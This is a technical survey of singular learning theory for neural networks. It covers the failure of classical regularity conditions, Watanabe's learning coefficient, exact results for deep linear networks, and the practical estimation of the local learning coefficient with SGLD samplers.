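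- The fitted weights (those with the highest likelihood) are at δ = I⁻¹Z/√n, so they are approximately normal around w₀ with covariance I⁻¹/n.
- The square roots of the diagonal entries of I⁻¹/n are the standard errors, the typical errors in the individual weights.
- Twice the log-likelihood gained by moving from w₀ to the best fit is ZᵀI⁻¹Z. With d weights, this has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. The likelihood-ratio test rejects w₀ when the gain is too large for that distribution.
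- In Bayesian statistics, we start with a prior distribution over the weights and use the data to update it to a posterior. The posterior approaches a normal distribution with covariance I⁻¹/n.
- The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Laplace's method replaces the integrand with a Gaussian of volume (2π/n)^(d/2)/√det I. Taking minus the logarithm and dropping constants gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), nLₙ(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where Lₙ is the average loss on the data and ŵ the fitted weights.

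Each regularity condition supports a step in these arguments:

| Condition | What it supports | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is identifiable | The fitted weights approach a single point, w₀ | They can end up anywhere on the fibre |
| w₀ is inside weight space, away from its edges | The gradient is zero at the best fit | The best fit can be on an edge, with a non-zero gradient |
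| The log-likelihood is smooth in the weights | The terms left out of the expansion become negligible | A kink near w₀ can keep them large |
| The Fisher matrix is invertible | We can solve for δ and divide by √det I | I⁻¹ does not exist, and the Gaussian has infinite volume |

Some violations of the theorems' conditions do little harm. A sign-flip symmetry gives the likelihood two identical peaks, but the theorems still hold around each one. If a ReLU rescaling makes the Fisher matrix singular, we can fix the scale of each neuron and count fewer free weights. When the parameter sensitivity is merely weak, all the conditions hold, but the sample size n may need to be enormous before the approximation is accurate.

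The likelihood-ratio test behaves differently when a parameter's true value lies on the edge of its allowed range. If a weight cannot be negative and its true value is zero, its best-fit value and the likelihood-ratio statistic are both exactly zero about half the time.

The model f(x) = w³x violates only the last condition, at w = 0. If the true slope is zero and n is one million, we can estimate the slope w³ to within about 0.001, so the typical error in w is about 0.1. The chi-squared test still works because every slope corresponds to exactly one w, but BIC fails because a smooth prior over w puts far more probability on slopes near zero than a smooth prior over slopes would.

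Having more weights than data is a separate problem. It can affect a regular model such as linear regression, and more examples fix it, whereas no amount of data can determine the incoming weights of an unused neuron.

### When is the Fisher matrix invertible?

For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons, if the input density is continuous and positive everywhere, the Fisher matrix is singular exactly when the network contains one of the redundant neurons that Sussmann's uniqueness theorem excludes. Fukumizu stated this result with a sketch of the proof in *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* and announced that the full proof would appear in a 1996 paper. In ReLU networks, by contrast, rescaling creates degenerate directions even when every neuron is needed.

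The proof starts by noting that if the Fisher matrix is singular, some combination of the output's derivatives is zero for every input. As in Fefferman's proof, we can extend the inputs to complex numbers, where each neuron's sigmoid becomes infinite at its own set of points. Infinities at different points cannot cancel, so each neuron's part of the combination must be zero on its own, which is impossible unless a neuron is redundant.

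Fukumizu used the theorem to keep the Fisher matrix invertible during training. The procedure deletes a neuron, or merges it with another, when doing so would change the output by an average squared amount below A/n, for some constant A. This makes the classical formulas usable again, but it also removes neurons that have a small effect on the output, because they can't be distinguished from neurons with no effect using a finite dataset.

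### Testing for an unnecessary neuron

Suppose we fit a·tanh(bx) to data whose true function is zero, with inputs of 1 and 2 equally likely. For a fixed b, this is a regression with one coefficient, a. Its likelihood-ratio statistic is the square of a standard normal variable U(b), which measures how strongly the noise correlates with tanh(bx). Since b is also free, the best fit uses whichever b makes U(b)² largest.

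The ratio of the network's outputs at the two inputs is tanh(2b)/tanh(b), which is always between 1 and 2. The possible directions (tanh b, tanh 2b) therefore cover an angle of about 18 degrees, and the statistic averages about 1.20. A chi-squared variable averages 1 with one degree of freedom and 2 with two, so the statistic follows neither distribution.

The discrepancy can grow without limit when the inputs are more varied. In *Likelihood Ratio of Unidentifiable Models and Multilayer Neural Networks*, Fukumizu considers tanh networks with biases and one continuous input. If the network has even one more hidden neuron than the true function needs, the probability that the likelihood ratio exceeds any fixed bound approaches one as the sample grows. With enough data, a chi-squared test would therefore almost always reject the network without the extra neuron, even though that network is sufficient.

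This happens because a redundant neuron can change the function in many nearly independent ways. Two spare neurons with steep slopes can form a bump over any short interval and fit the noise there. With k separate intervals, placing the bump where it fits best amounts to taking the largest of about k independent normal variables. That maximum is roughly √(2 log k), so the log-likelihood rises by about log k. The number of usable intervals grows as a power of n, so with two or more redundant neurons the likelihood ratio can reach order log n. Fukumizu's argument generalises one that Hartigan made in 1985 for mixtures of two normal distributions.

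The steep slopes require large weights. *Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (Rynkiewicz, 2008) proves that if the weights are restricted to a suitable bounded set, an appropriate information criterion selects the true number of hidden neurons as the sample size grows.

### Watanabe's volume law

Watanabe's theory measures how much of weight space fits the data almost as well as the best weights do. Let K(w) be the excess loss, the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds its minimum. If the model contains the true distribution, K(w) is the KL divergence from that distribution to the predictions at w. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, shows that the volume of weights with K(w) < ε, measured by the prior, behaves for small ε like

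constant × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, K is a quadratic bowl whose width is proportional to √ε in each of d directions, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2 and m = 1.

If the best weights form a smooth surface, only the directions that leave the surface contribute to λ. The network w₂w₁x has two weights, but near the fibre w₁w₂ = 1 the excess loss rises in only one direction, so λ = ½. A continuous symmetry therefore lowers λ by ½ for each of its dimensions. The fibre is infinitely long, but the theory assumes a bounded weight space, so the volume is finite, and the size of the bound affects only the constant.

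The volume law also gives the marginal likelihood. Apart from random fluctuations, weights with excess loss K contribute in proportion to exp(−nK), so those with K well above 1/n hardly count. The integral is therefore roughly the volume at ε = 1/n, or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, called the free energy, is

nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a random term that stays bounded

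BIC is the special case λ = d/2, m = 1. The singular BIC of Drton and Plummer replaces d/2 with a value for λ. When no formula for λ is available, researchers can estimate it by sampling weights.

λ also determines how well the model predicts. If we average the predictions over the posterior, the expected loss on a new example exceeds its minimum by about λ/n, because the expected test loss is the amount by which the expected free energy rises with one more observation. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which estimates test loss from training loss by adding d/n, fails in singular models. Watanabe's replacement, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), instead adds the posterior variance of each observation's log-probability, averaged over the data.

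Watanabe calculates λ using a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. If K is analytic (equal to its power series near every point), we can choose new coordinates u in which K is locally a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)⋯u_d^(2k_d). The change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor proportional to |u₁^(h₁)⋯u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value together. For f(x) = w³x with true slope zero, K is proportional to w⁶, so λ = 1/6.

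### The two-weight network again

For the model a·tanh(bx) with true function zero, K equals a²b² times a positive factor, so it is already a product of even powers. Both coordinates give (0 + 1)/2, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

We can check this by finding the area of the unit square where a²b² < ε, or ab < √ε. For a below √ε, every b qualifies. For larger a, b can go up to √ε/a. The area is therefore

√ε + ∫ from √ε to 1 of (√ε/a) da = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε))

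For ε equal to one millionth, this is about 0.0079. The regular excess loss a² + b² gives a quarter-disc of area about 0.00000079, 10,000 times smaller.

| Model, with true function zero | Weights | λ | m | Penalty at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·tanh(bx) | 2 | ½ | 2 | 4.3 |
| Linear, cx | 1 | ½ | 1 | 6.9 |
| Regular two-weight model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 13.8 |

BIC's penalty for the tanh network would be 13.8, which underestimates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 14,000, ignoring constants. The network's correct penalty is smaller than that of a linear model with one weight.

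These values depend on the true function, so an architecture has no single learning coefficient. For example, if the data come from the model with a = b = 1, the model is regular around both best settings, so λ = 1 and BIC's penalty is correct.

The local learning coefficient is ½ at every point on the two axes, including the origin, where they cross. Only the multiplicity distinguishes the origin from the other points, but it has a noticeable effect on the volume. At ε = one millionth, about 42% of the near-optimal area is in the corner where both weights are below 0.1, although that corner makes up 1% of the square.

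With inputs of 1 and 2 as before, Bayesian averaging gives an expected excess test loss of about 0.5/n. Maximum likelihood gives about 0.6/n, which is half the average likelihood-ratio statistic, divided by n. The classical formula d/(2n) predicts 1/n for both. Watanabe shows more generally that in singular models, maximum likelihood reaches a lower training loss than Bayesian averaging but a higher test loss.

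λ depends on the prior as well. Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to √det I, is zero at singular points, and Watanabe notes that it makes λ at least d/2 in singular models. The smaller penalties above therefore require a prior that does not vanish where the neuron is unused.

### Learning coefficients we know exactly

In small cases, we can sometimes find λ by splitting the excess loss into terms with no weights in common and adding their coefficients. Watanabe's 2012 paper calculates λ for a network with three weights and excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c′ = ab + c gives c′² + a²b⁴. The first term contributes ½, and the second contributes ¼, the smaller of ½ for a and ¼ for b. So λ = ¾, compared with 3/2 for a regular model.

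*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds λ exactly for models with two weights, whenever a polynomial can replace K. The algorithm plots each term of the polynomial by its exponents, so a²b² is the point (2, 2). It then takes the smallest convex region that contains these points and everything above and to the right of them. The diagonal enters this region at a point (δ, δ), and λ = 1/δ. This gives ½ for a²b² and 1 for a² + b².

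The rule can fail in badly chosen coordinates. For the excess loss (a + b)², it gives 1, but the right answer is ½ because the loss depends only on a + b. The algorithm detects such cases and changes coordinates before applying the rule.

Deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, have a complete formula. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives it for any depth and any layer widths. Applied to networks without biases whose layers all have width 10, it gives:

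| Weight matrices | Weights | d/2, as in BIC | λ, true map zero | λ, true map of rank 5 | λ, true map of rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 27.5 | 45 | 50 |

Biases add half the number of outputs, here 5, to every value of λ. The last column shows the effect of symmetry alone. When the true map has full rank, each additional matrix adds 100 weights and 100 dimensions of freedom in choosing the basis between layers, so λ stays at 50. When the true map has lower rank, singular degeneracy reduces λ further. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also find that λ can fall with depth in polynomial networks that reuse the same two weights.

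The formula applies only if the true function is linear and the network can represent it, assumptions stated in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024).

In *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, Kurumadani (2026) derives upper bounds on the local learning coefficient for non-linear networks with one hidden layer. ("Three-layer" counts the input and output layers.) The bounds cover any non-polynomial analytic activation function, and polynomial ones when the true function is zero. Kurumadani derives them by expanding the network's function near the singular point. For a sum of terms aᵢ tanh(bᵢx), the coefficient of x is Σaᵢbᵢ, the coefficient of x³ is proportional to Σaᵢbᵢ³, and so on.

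Kurumadani uses these powers of b to bound λ. For a network with ten neurons, one input, one output and a true function of zero, the calculation starts with 10, the number of incoming weights, and subtracts 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on in order. The first three terms add up to 9, and the remaining 1 covers a seventh of the next term. The bound on λ is half the number of terms subtracted, (3 + 1/7)/2, or about 1.57. BIC would use 10, half the network's 20 weights.

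Each neuron that the true function needs adds 1 to the bound, which is half the neuron's number of weights. The other neurons add much less. For tanh networks with a single input, the bound agrees with the exact values Aoyagi had found. With more inputs, it can be too high. For the linear network with two matrices of width 10, it gives 50 instead of 37.5.

### Does non-identifiability help networks learn?

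Chatterjee and Sudijono argue that non-identifiability, which statisticians usually treat as a defect, gives neural networks an ability that most classical models lack. They ask whether the best possible fit with unlimited data always beats the constant prediction E[Y] when the average value of Y depends on the input X.

They prove that it does for networks with at least one hidden layer and a linear output. The result requires inputs with a probability density for tanh-like neurons, and at least two neurons in the last hidden layer for ReLU networks. The proof shows that if the average of Y depends on X, that average differs between the two sides of some flat boundary in input space. A steep neuron can approximate a step at that boundary, and the output weight and bias can set the right height on each side.

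Their second theorem covers smooth models that can produce a constant function at some weight setting θ₀. Suppose the Fisher matrix at θ₀ is invertible, and any weights that produce nearly the same function as θ₀ are close to θ₀. Then, under mild further conditions, there is a non-constant relationship for which the model's best fit is still that constant function.

To construct one, we choose a function g that has mean zero and is uncorrelated with all d partial derivatives of the model at θ₀. This is possible if X takes more than d + 1 values. When the relationship is weak enough, moving away from θ₀ worsens the fit more than it improves it.

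One example is logistic regression with a single input x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose Y = 1 with probability ½ + ε when |x| is above 0.67 and ½ − ε otherwise. For small ε, the best logistic curve is flat at ½, because a rising or falling curve gains as much on one side as it loses on the other. A network with one hidden neuron can put a step at x = 0.67, predicting ½ + ε to the right and ½ − ε/3 to the left, which captures about a third of the explainable variation.

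The construction fails for neural networks because a neuron with zero outgoing weight can have any incoming weights, and each choice gives a different first-order change to the function as the outgoing weight moves away from zero. A relationship could go undetected only if it were uncorrelated with all of these changes, and no non-constant relationship is. The same freedom in the incoming weights lets the network fit noise, which is why Fukumizu's likelihood ratio grows.

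The two theorems show that a smooth model with this ability must violate an identifiability condition, but not that every non-identifiable model has the ability. The model (u + v)x + c is non-identifiable because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves its output unchanged, but it can only fit straight lines. An unused neuron helps a model gain this ability, but this kind of symmetry doesn't. The improvement over a constant may also be tiny, and neither theorem shows whether training would find it.

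### How far does the theory apply to trained networks?

The free-energy formula holds for a fixed network as n goes to infinity, but large networks may be far from that limit. In the two-weight network, suppose the true weights are a = 0.01 and b = 1. The model is regular there, so λ = 1. However, the expected log-likelihood differs from that of the zero function by one unit only after about 26,500 observations. With far fewer observations, the posterior spreads along both axes as if the true function were zero, and using λ = ½ in the formula is more accurate. Watanabe describes how such transitions occur as the sample grows. The volume at ε = 1/n is still meaningful at any finite n, but it combines the effects of singular degeneracy and weak sensitivity.

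The theory also assumes independent observations, which is a problem for language models because neighbouring words are strongly dependent. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues call the extension to dependent data an open research direction.

A more serious problem is that the true distribution may be outside the model, as it almost certainly is for a language model. The formula can still hold if the variance of the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and w shrinks at least as fast as K(w). Watanabe shows that this condition is met if the model contains the true distribution or is regular around the best weights, but it can fail otherwise.

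For example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts two numbers with means (w, w²), and the true means are (0, ½). The excess loss is ½w⁴, because the second error shrinks as the first grows. The predictions change in proportion to w, so noise can shift the log-likelihood by about √n·w. Fitting the noise then raises the maximum log-likelihood by about n^(1/3), up to a constant factor. When n is one million, n^(1/3) is 100, while log n is only 13.8. We cannot easily check whether something similar happens in a large network.

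ReLU networks create a further difficulty because their excess loss need not be analytic. For the neuron a[bx]₊, λ is still ½ if inputs are both positive and negative, because the excess loss is a²b² times a positive constant that depends only on the sign of b. But if every input is positive, the neuron outputs zero whenever b is negative. The excess loss is then zero on half of weight space, so the volume of weights with excess loss below ε does not shrink to zero as ε does, and λ = 0. An analytic excess loss can't behave this way unless it is zero everywhere. Aoyagi extends the exact results to ReLU networks with one hidden layer by dividing the inputs into regions where the same neurons are active.

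Finally, the free energy describes a Bayesian posterior, but networks are trained by gradient descent. In the two-weight network with true function zero, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² nearly constant near the origin. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.3) ends near (0.4, 0), and only runs with |a| = |b| reach the origin. But the posterior puts a disproportionate share of its probability near the origin. We therefore can't assume that training tends to find weights with a small λ just because the posterior favors them.

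*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where the loss is not a log-likelihood, but the result still concerns a posterior. The local learning coefficient also supports a weaker claim that does not rely on a posterior. It describes how the volume of nearly equivalent weights shrinks around a trained network, and this volume does not depend on how training reached that network.

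## Can the learning coefficient be measured in a trained network?

Exact formulas for the learning coefficient exist for only a few kinds of network, so researchers estimate it by sampling for the rest. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual method, which starts from the trained weights w*, moves them at random while keeping them close to w*, and measures how much the loss rises.

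### From the volume law to an estimate

When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. Suppose we draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβK), where K is the excess loss and β > 0 is the inverse temperature. The excess loss of a draw then has a density proportional to K^(λ−1) exp(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

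In practice, we know only the average loss Lₙ on n examples, and we want to stay near w*. Lau and colleagues therefore draw weights from

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

This is a tempered posterior, which is flatter than the ordinary Bayesian posterior when β is below 1. The localisation strength γ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights close to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the draws − Lₙ(w*))

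Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because Watanabe had proved that, with this choice, the estimate is correct on average as n goes to infinity if the draws come from a bounded region. They only conjecture that the limit is also the LLC for the version with a Gaussian pull towards w*, under conditions on γ that they leave to future work.

The estimate can be wrong at finite n even if the sampling is perfect. For example, the excess loss a²b² has an LLC of ½ at the origin, but with n = 1 million the exact average gives about 0.43 for γ = 1 and about 0.28 for γ = 100.

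### Drawing the weights

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws the weights by adding noise to gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples and updates the weights by

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × noise

where ε is the step size and the noise is an independent standard normal variable for each weight. The gradient pulls the weights towards lower loss and the noise pushes them away, so the loss rises until the two balance. We discard the steps before this point, called the burn-in, and average the loss over the rest.

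| Setting | What it controls | If it is too small | If it is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | How far each step moves | The weights don't spread out in time, so the estimate is too low | The estimate is too high or the numbers overflow |
| nβ | The typical excess loss of a draw, about λ/(nβ) | Draws come from far above the minimum | Sampling needs very small steps |
| Localisation γ | How far the weights can drift | The weights may reach a different minimum | The pull towards w* drowns out the loss |

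Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, let A = nβh + γ. Exact sampling gives a variance of 1/A, but SGLD with step size ε gives 1/[A(1 − εA/4)]. This is twice the correct value when εA = 2, and infinite when εA reaches 4. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and because a direction needs about 2/(εA) steps to settle, flatter directions take much longer.

A negative estimate means the average loss during sampling was lower than the loss at w*. Either w* was not near a minimum, or sampling moved the weights to a region of lower loss. In both cases, the result doesn't describe the volume around w*. A larger γ or a shorter run may make the estimate positive, but can do so by preventing exploration. If the loss is still drifting upwards at the end of a run, the weights have not settled and the estimate is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that the underestimate can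 be significant even when the drift is slow.

They also recommend checking how often the steps would be accepted by a related sampler that tests each one for numerical error, and aiming for 90–95%. Their guide says to increase the step size if the rate is lower, but its reasoning implies that the step size should be decreased. Many choices still rest on judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses the same kind of sampler for a related measurement, describes trying many settings and judging them mainly from plots of the loss.

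The length of the sampling run can also restrict the weights' movement far more than γ does. For networks with about 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps. In a flat direction, the noise moves a weight by only about 0.03 over the whole run, while γ = 1 would allow it to move by about 1.

### How much of the estimate is ordinary curvature?

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic around w*, with Hessian eigenvalues hᵢ. The tempered posterior is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ) along the i-th eigenvector, so the average rise in loss is ½ Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives

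λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ)

This is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with the scale s equal to nβ/γ. In the earlier example with three eigenvalues, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 1.45 as s goes from 0.1 to 1,000, although the true LLC is always 1.5. A low estimate can therefore come from weak sensitivity, even when no direction is degenerate.

If a run is too short for the weights to settle, the estimate may be even less informative. At first the weights spread freely, and their variance after t steps is about εt. If we average over all T steps, the estimate is about ¼nβεT times the trace of the Hessian. It then measures ordinary sharpness, which changes when we rescale a ReLU network.

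Once the weights have settled, rescaling affects the estimate less. In the network w₂w₁x, the non-zero Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). With nβ = γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives 0.33 and 0.50, but with nβ = 70,000 it gives 0.50 at both points. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) rescaled layers of small ReLU networks across eight orders of magnitude and found no change in the estimate beyond sampling error. They set each weight's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which we can't do without knowing how a trained network's neurons are scaled.

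The estimate can reflect more than curvature when higher-order terms matter. For a²b² at the origin, the Hessian is zero, so the quadratic formula gives zero, while the sampled estimate of about 0.43 is close to the LLC of ½. One could look for singular degeneracy in a trained network by comparing the sampled estimate with the quadratic formula at the same settings. A difference would show that the loss isn't quadratic at that scale, but either singular degeneracy or ordinary higher-order terms could cause it.

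### Estimates for one component

Wang and colleagues proposed the refined LLC in 2025. It restricts the calculation to one component, such as an attention head, by freezing all the other weights and adding noise only to that component's weights. Another version restricts the data instead.

The LLCs of separate components don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In w₂w₁x with w₁ = w₂ = 1, each weight has an LLC of ½ when we freeze the other, but the LLC of both together is also ½. A frozen weight can't compensate for a change in the other. A restricted LLC therefore describes a component with all other weights held fixed, and it doesn't reflect symmetries that also change weights outside the component.

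Different components may also receive different settings. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes a sweep over small networks trained on bracket strings, with nβ = 1.77 throughout:

| What moves | Step size | γ | Updates averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attention head | 0.000025 | 0.012 | 160 |
| One MLP (a block of ordinary neurons) | 0.000015 | 0.025 | 160 |
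| One layer | 0.00001 | 0.050 | 180 |
| Full model | 0.000005 | 0.100 | 210 |

The averages include the burn-in, which tends to lower an estimate. For a single head, a direction would need a curvature of about 280 to settle within 160 steps. If most of the curvature is lower than that, the results are close to a rescaled Hessian trace. They may still be useful for comparing heads, but a comparison between a head and a whole layer would also reflect the difference in settings. In larger models, sampling can also leave the region where the network's predictions stay the same, as happens with standard draws in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights.

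### Tests against known values

Deep linear networks are the main test of the estimator because Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 such networks, in six size classes from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and used only the last 10% of each run. Their estimates follow the theoretical values closely across the whole range, including when they first trained the networks by gradient descent. They plot the relative errors but don't state an average error for any size. Some runs failed because of numerical overflow, and the largest class has only 54 networks.

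Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that this test compared the estimates with a lower bound. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the best weight settings, but the test used randomly generated ones, and the difference can be large. For example, when the product of two 10×10 weight matrices should be zero, the formula gives 37.5. If the first matrix is invertible and the second is zero, however, the LLC is 50, because near that point the product is zero only if all 100 entries of the second matrix are zero, and each entry contributes ½.

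Non-linear networks are harder to test. In a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step and corrects numerical errors. The two samplers' estimates agreed on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, which suggests that using small batches did little harm. Both estimates could still be far from the true LLC, and Furman and Lau leave open how accurate such estimates are in non-linear networks.

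### A benchmark for samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland calculated the exact LLC at the weights they tested, using two groups of deep linear networks. Networks in the first group had up to 100 million weights each and were set to the most degenerate of the best settings. Those in the second had up to about 10,000 weights each and were set to more typical settings, where calculating the LLC takes much more work.

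One study compared SGLD with four other samplers. Two of these adapt the step size for each weight, which helps when some directions are much steeper than others. For example, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of its gradient and scales the noise to match.

Each of the five samplers had an average error near zero at some step sizes, but many plain SGLD runs overflowed at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range, varied less between runs, and more often ranked pairs of networks in the right order. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version gave estimates far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights, and the loss showed obvious spikes. The other adaptive sampler, which resembles the Adam optimiser, deteriorated more gradually.

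Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated the LLC of attention heads in a four-layer language model. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version visibly failed, but plain SGLD could return plausible values that they judged to be wrong. They based this judgement on how consistent the estimates were, because no exact values are available for these heads. A plausible value from plain SGLD is therefore weak evidence that the settings were right.

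The errors also depended on how degenerate the weights were. Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate settings but was accurate at typical ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated it at typical settings. In studies that follow the LLC during training, a change in degeneracy can therefore change the sampler's error as well as the true value.

Langevin sampling with fixed steps can diverge if the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance, because a large random move can land where the next step overshoots even further. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when N is at least 2. The estimates still work much better than the available theorems would lead us to expect, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list explaining why as an open problem.

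Deep linear networks also have only some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of independent conditions that the best weights satisfy nearby. In the model w³x with true slope zero, the best weights satisfy one condition, w = 0, but the LLC is 1/6, not 1/2. A sampler that is accurate on deep linear networks may therefore still be inaccurate on models like this one.

### How the settings affect the result

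*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises only after much more training. The paper reports that the final LLC estimate has a log-linear relation to γ. The quadratic formula may explain this, because in a sloppy spectrum MacKay's count changes with the logarithm of the scale, and the scale here is nβ/γ.

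*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the localisation radius as a choice of scale. A direction contributes half of its full share to the LLC estimate when its curvature equals γ/(nβ). This threshold varies enormously in practice. It was about 0.000014 for the largest deep linear networks. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses SGLD on Gemma 2 9B to measure something other than the LLC, and its settings of γ = 50,000 and nβ = 300 give a threshold of about 167.

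In December 2025, Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested how the estimate grows with the size of a problem. Three kinds of model gave different results:

- **Polynomials of degree up to about 1,000.** These are regular models, so the LLC should be half the number of coefficients. The estimates were lower, and they fell further when the inputs covered a narrower interval.
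- **Products of two matrices.** For 100 inputs and outputs and rank r, theory gives 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve was about 87.3r − 0.43r² plus a constant, which is 11–13% too low if we ignore the constant.
- **Autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct their inputs.** The estimates grew almost exactly in proportion to the dimension of the data, but there was no theoretical value to compare them with.

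Weak sensitivity explains why restricting the inputs to an interval lowers the LLC better than Lakkapragada's account does. Lakkapragada suggests that the restriction makes different polynomials compute the same function, but two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean square of x²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so changing its coefficient barely changes the output. With γ = 1 and the usual β for the experiment's 500 examples, the quadratic formula implies that this coefficient contributes about one trillionth to the LLC instead of ½. The sample size also matters, because 500 examples can constrain at most 500 of the 1,001 coefficients of a polynomial of degree 1,000.

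### Which comparisons can the estimates support?

The case for using the estimates is strongest when comparing networks that differ in only one training choice. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, batch size or momentum. Within each set of experiments, they kept the sampler settings fixed and used five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum went with lower estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) and higher test accuracy, even among networks whose training loss had fallen to zero. They call the estimates uncalibrated because the true LLCs are unknown.

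The loss must also stay the same. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* compares agents trained with different objectives by estimating all their LLCs under one fixed loss.

The ranking of networks can depend on which settings we fix. Suppose network A has one direction of curvature 100, network B has two directions of curvature 0.01, and all other directions are flat. With nβ/γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives 0.50 for A and 0.01 for B. With nβ/γ = 10,000, it gives 0.50 for A and 0.99 for B, which reverses the ranking. A ranking is more convincing if it stays the same over a wide range of settings and with more than one sampler.

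Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret. Lau and colleagues give the example f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1. The LLC is ½ when the model computes f₁ and 1/16 when it computes f₂, even if f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. A lower LLC means that more nearby weights work almost as well, not that the function is simpler.

Nothing yet justifies reading the estimate as an absolute number of effective parameters in large non-linear networks. More exact results would help, such as the formula Cullen and colleagues derive for networks whose hidden neurons square their input. With K neurons, d inputs and p outputs, the LLC is K(d + p − 1)/2 under suitable conditions, if the network is not too wide. This is half the number of weights left after removing one rescaling per neuron. So the formula could be used to test samplers on a non-linear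 network, but not to test how they handle degeneracy beyond this rescaling symmetry.

### Reading singular structure from the Fisher matrix

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, proposes avoiding sampling by using the rate at which the Fisher value approaches zero near a singular point. This rate can show the order at which the function starts to change, which the Fisher matrix at the point itself cannot show.

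Suppose the KL divergence shrinks like t^(2k) as we approach the singular point along a path, where t is the distance from that point. The change in the predictions is then proportional to t^k, and its derivative to t^(k−1). The Fisher value in that direction is the average square of this derivative, so it shrinks like t^(2(k−1)). On a log-log plot of the Fisher value against t, the slope α is therefore 2(k−1), which gives k = 1 + α/2. Where the best weights form a smooth surface, this direction contributes 1/(2k) to the learning coefficient, and each ordinary quadratic direction contributes ½.

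For the model w³x with true slope zero and inputs with mean square 1, the Fisher value is 9w⁴. It falls from 0.0009 at w = 0.1 to 0.00000009 at w = 0.01, which is a slope of 4 on a log-log plot. This gives k = 3 and the correct learning coefficient of 1/6.

The rule for a smooth surface can give the wrong value where surfaces cross. In the two-weight network, the best weights for the zero function form two crossing lines. If we approach the crossing diagonally, the slope is 2, so k = 2 and the rule gives ¼ instead of ½. Shirodkar extends the method to crossings by finding the order for each surface separately, but we have to identify the surfaces first.

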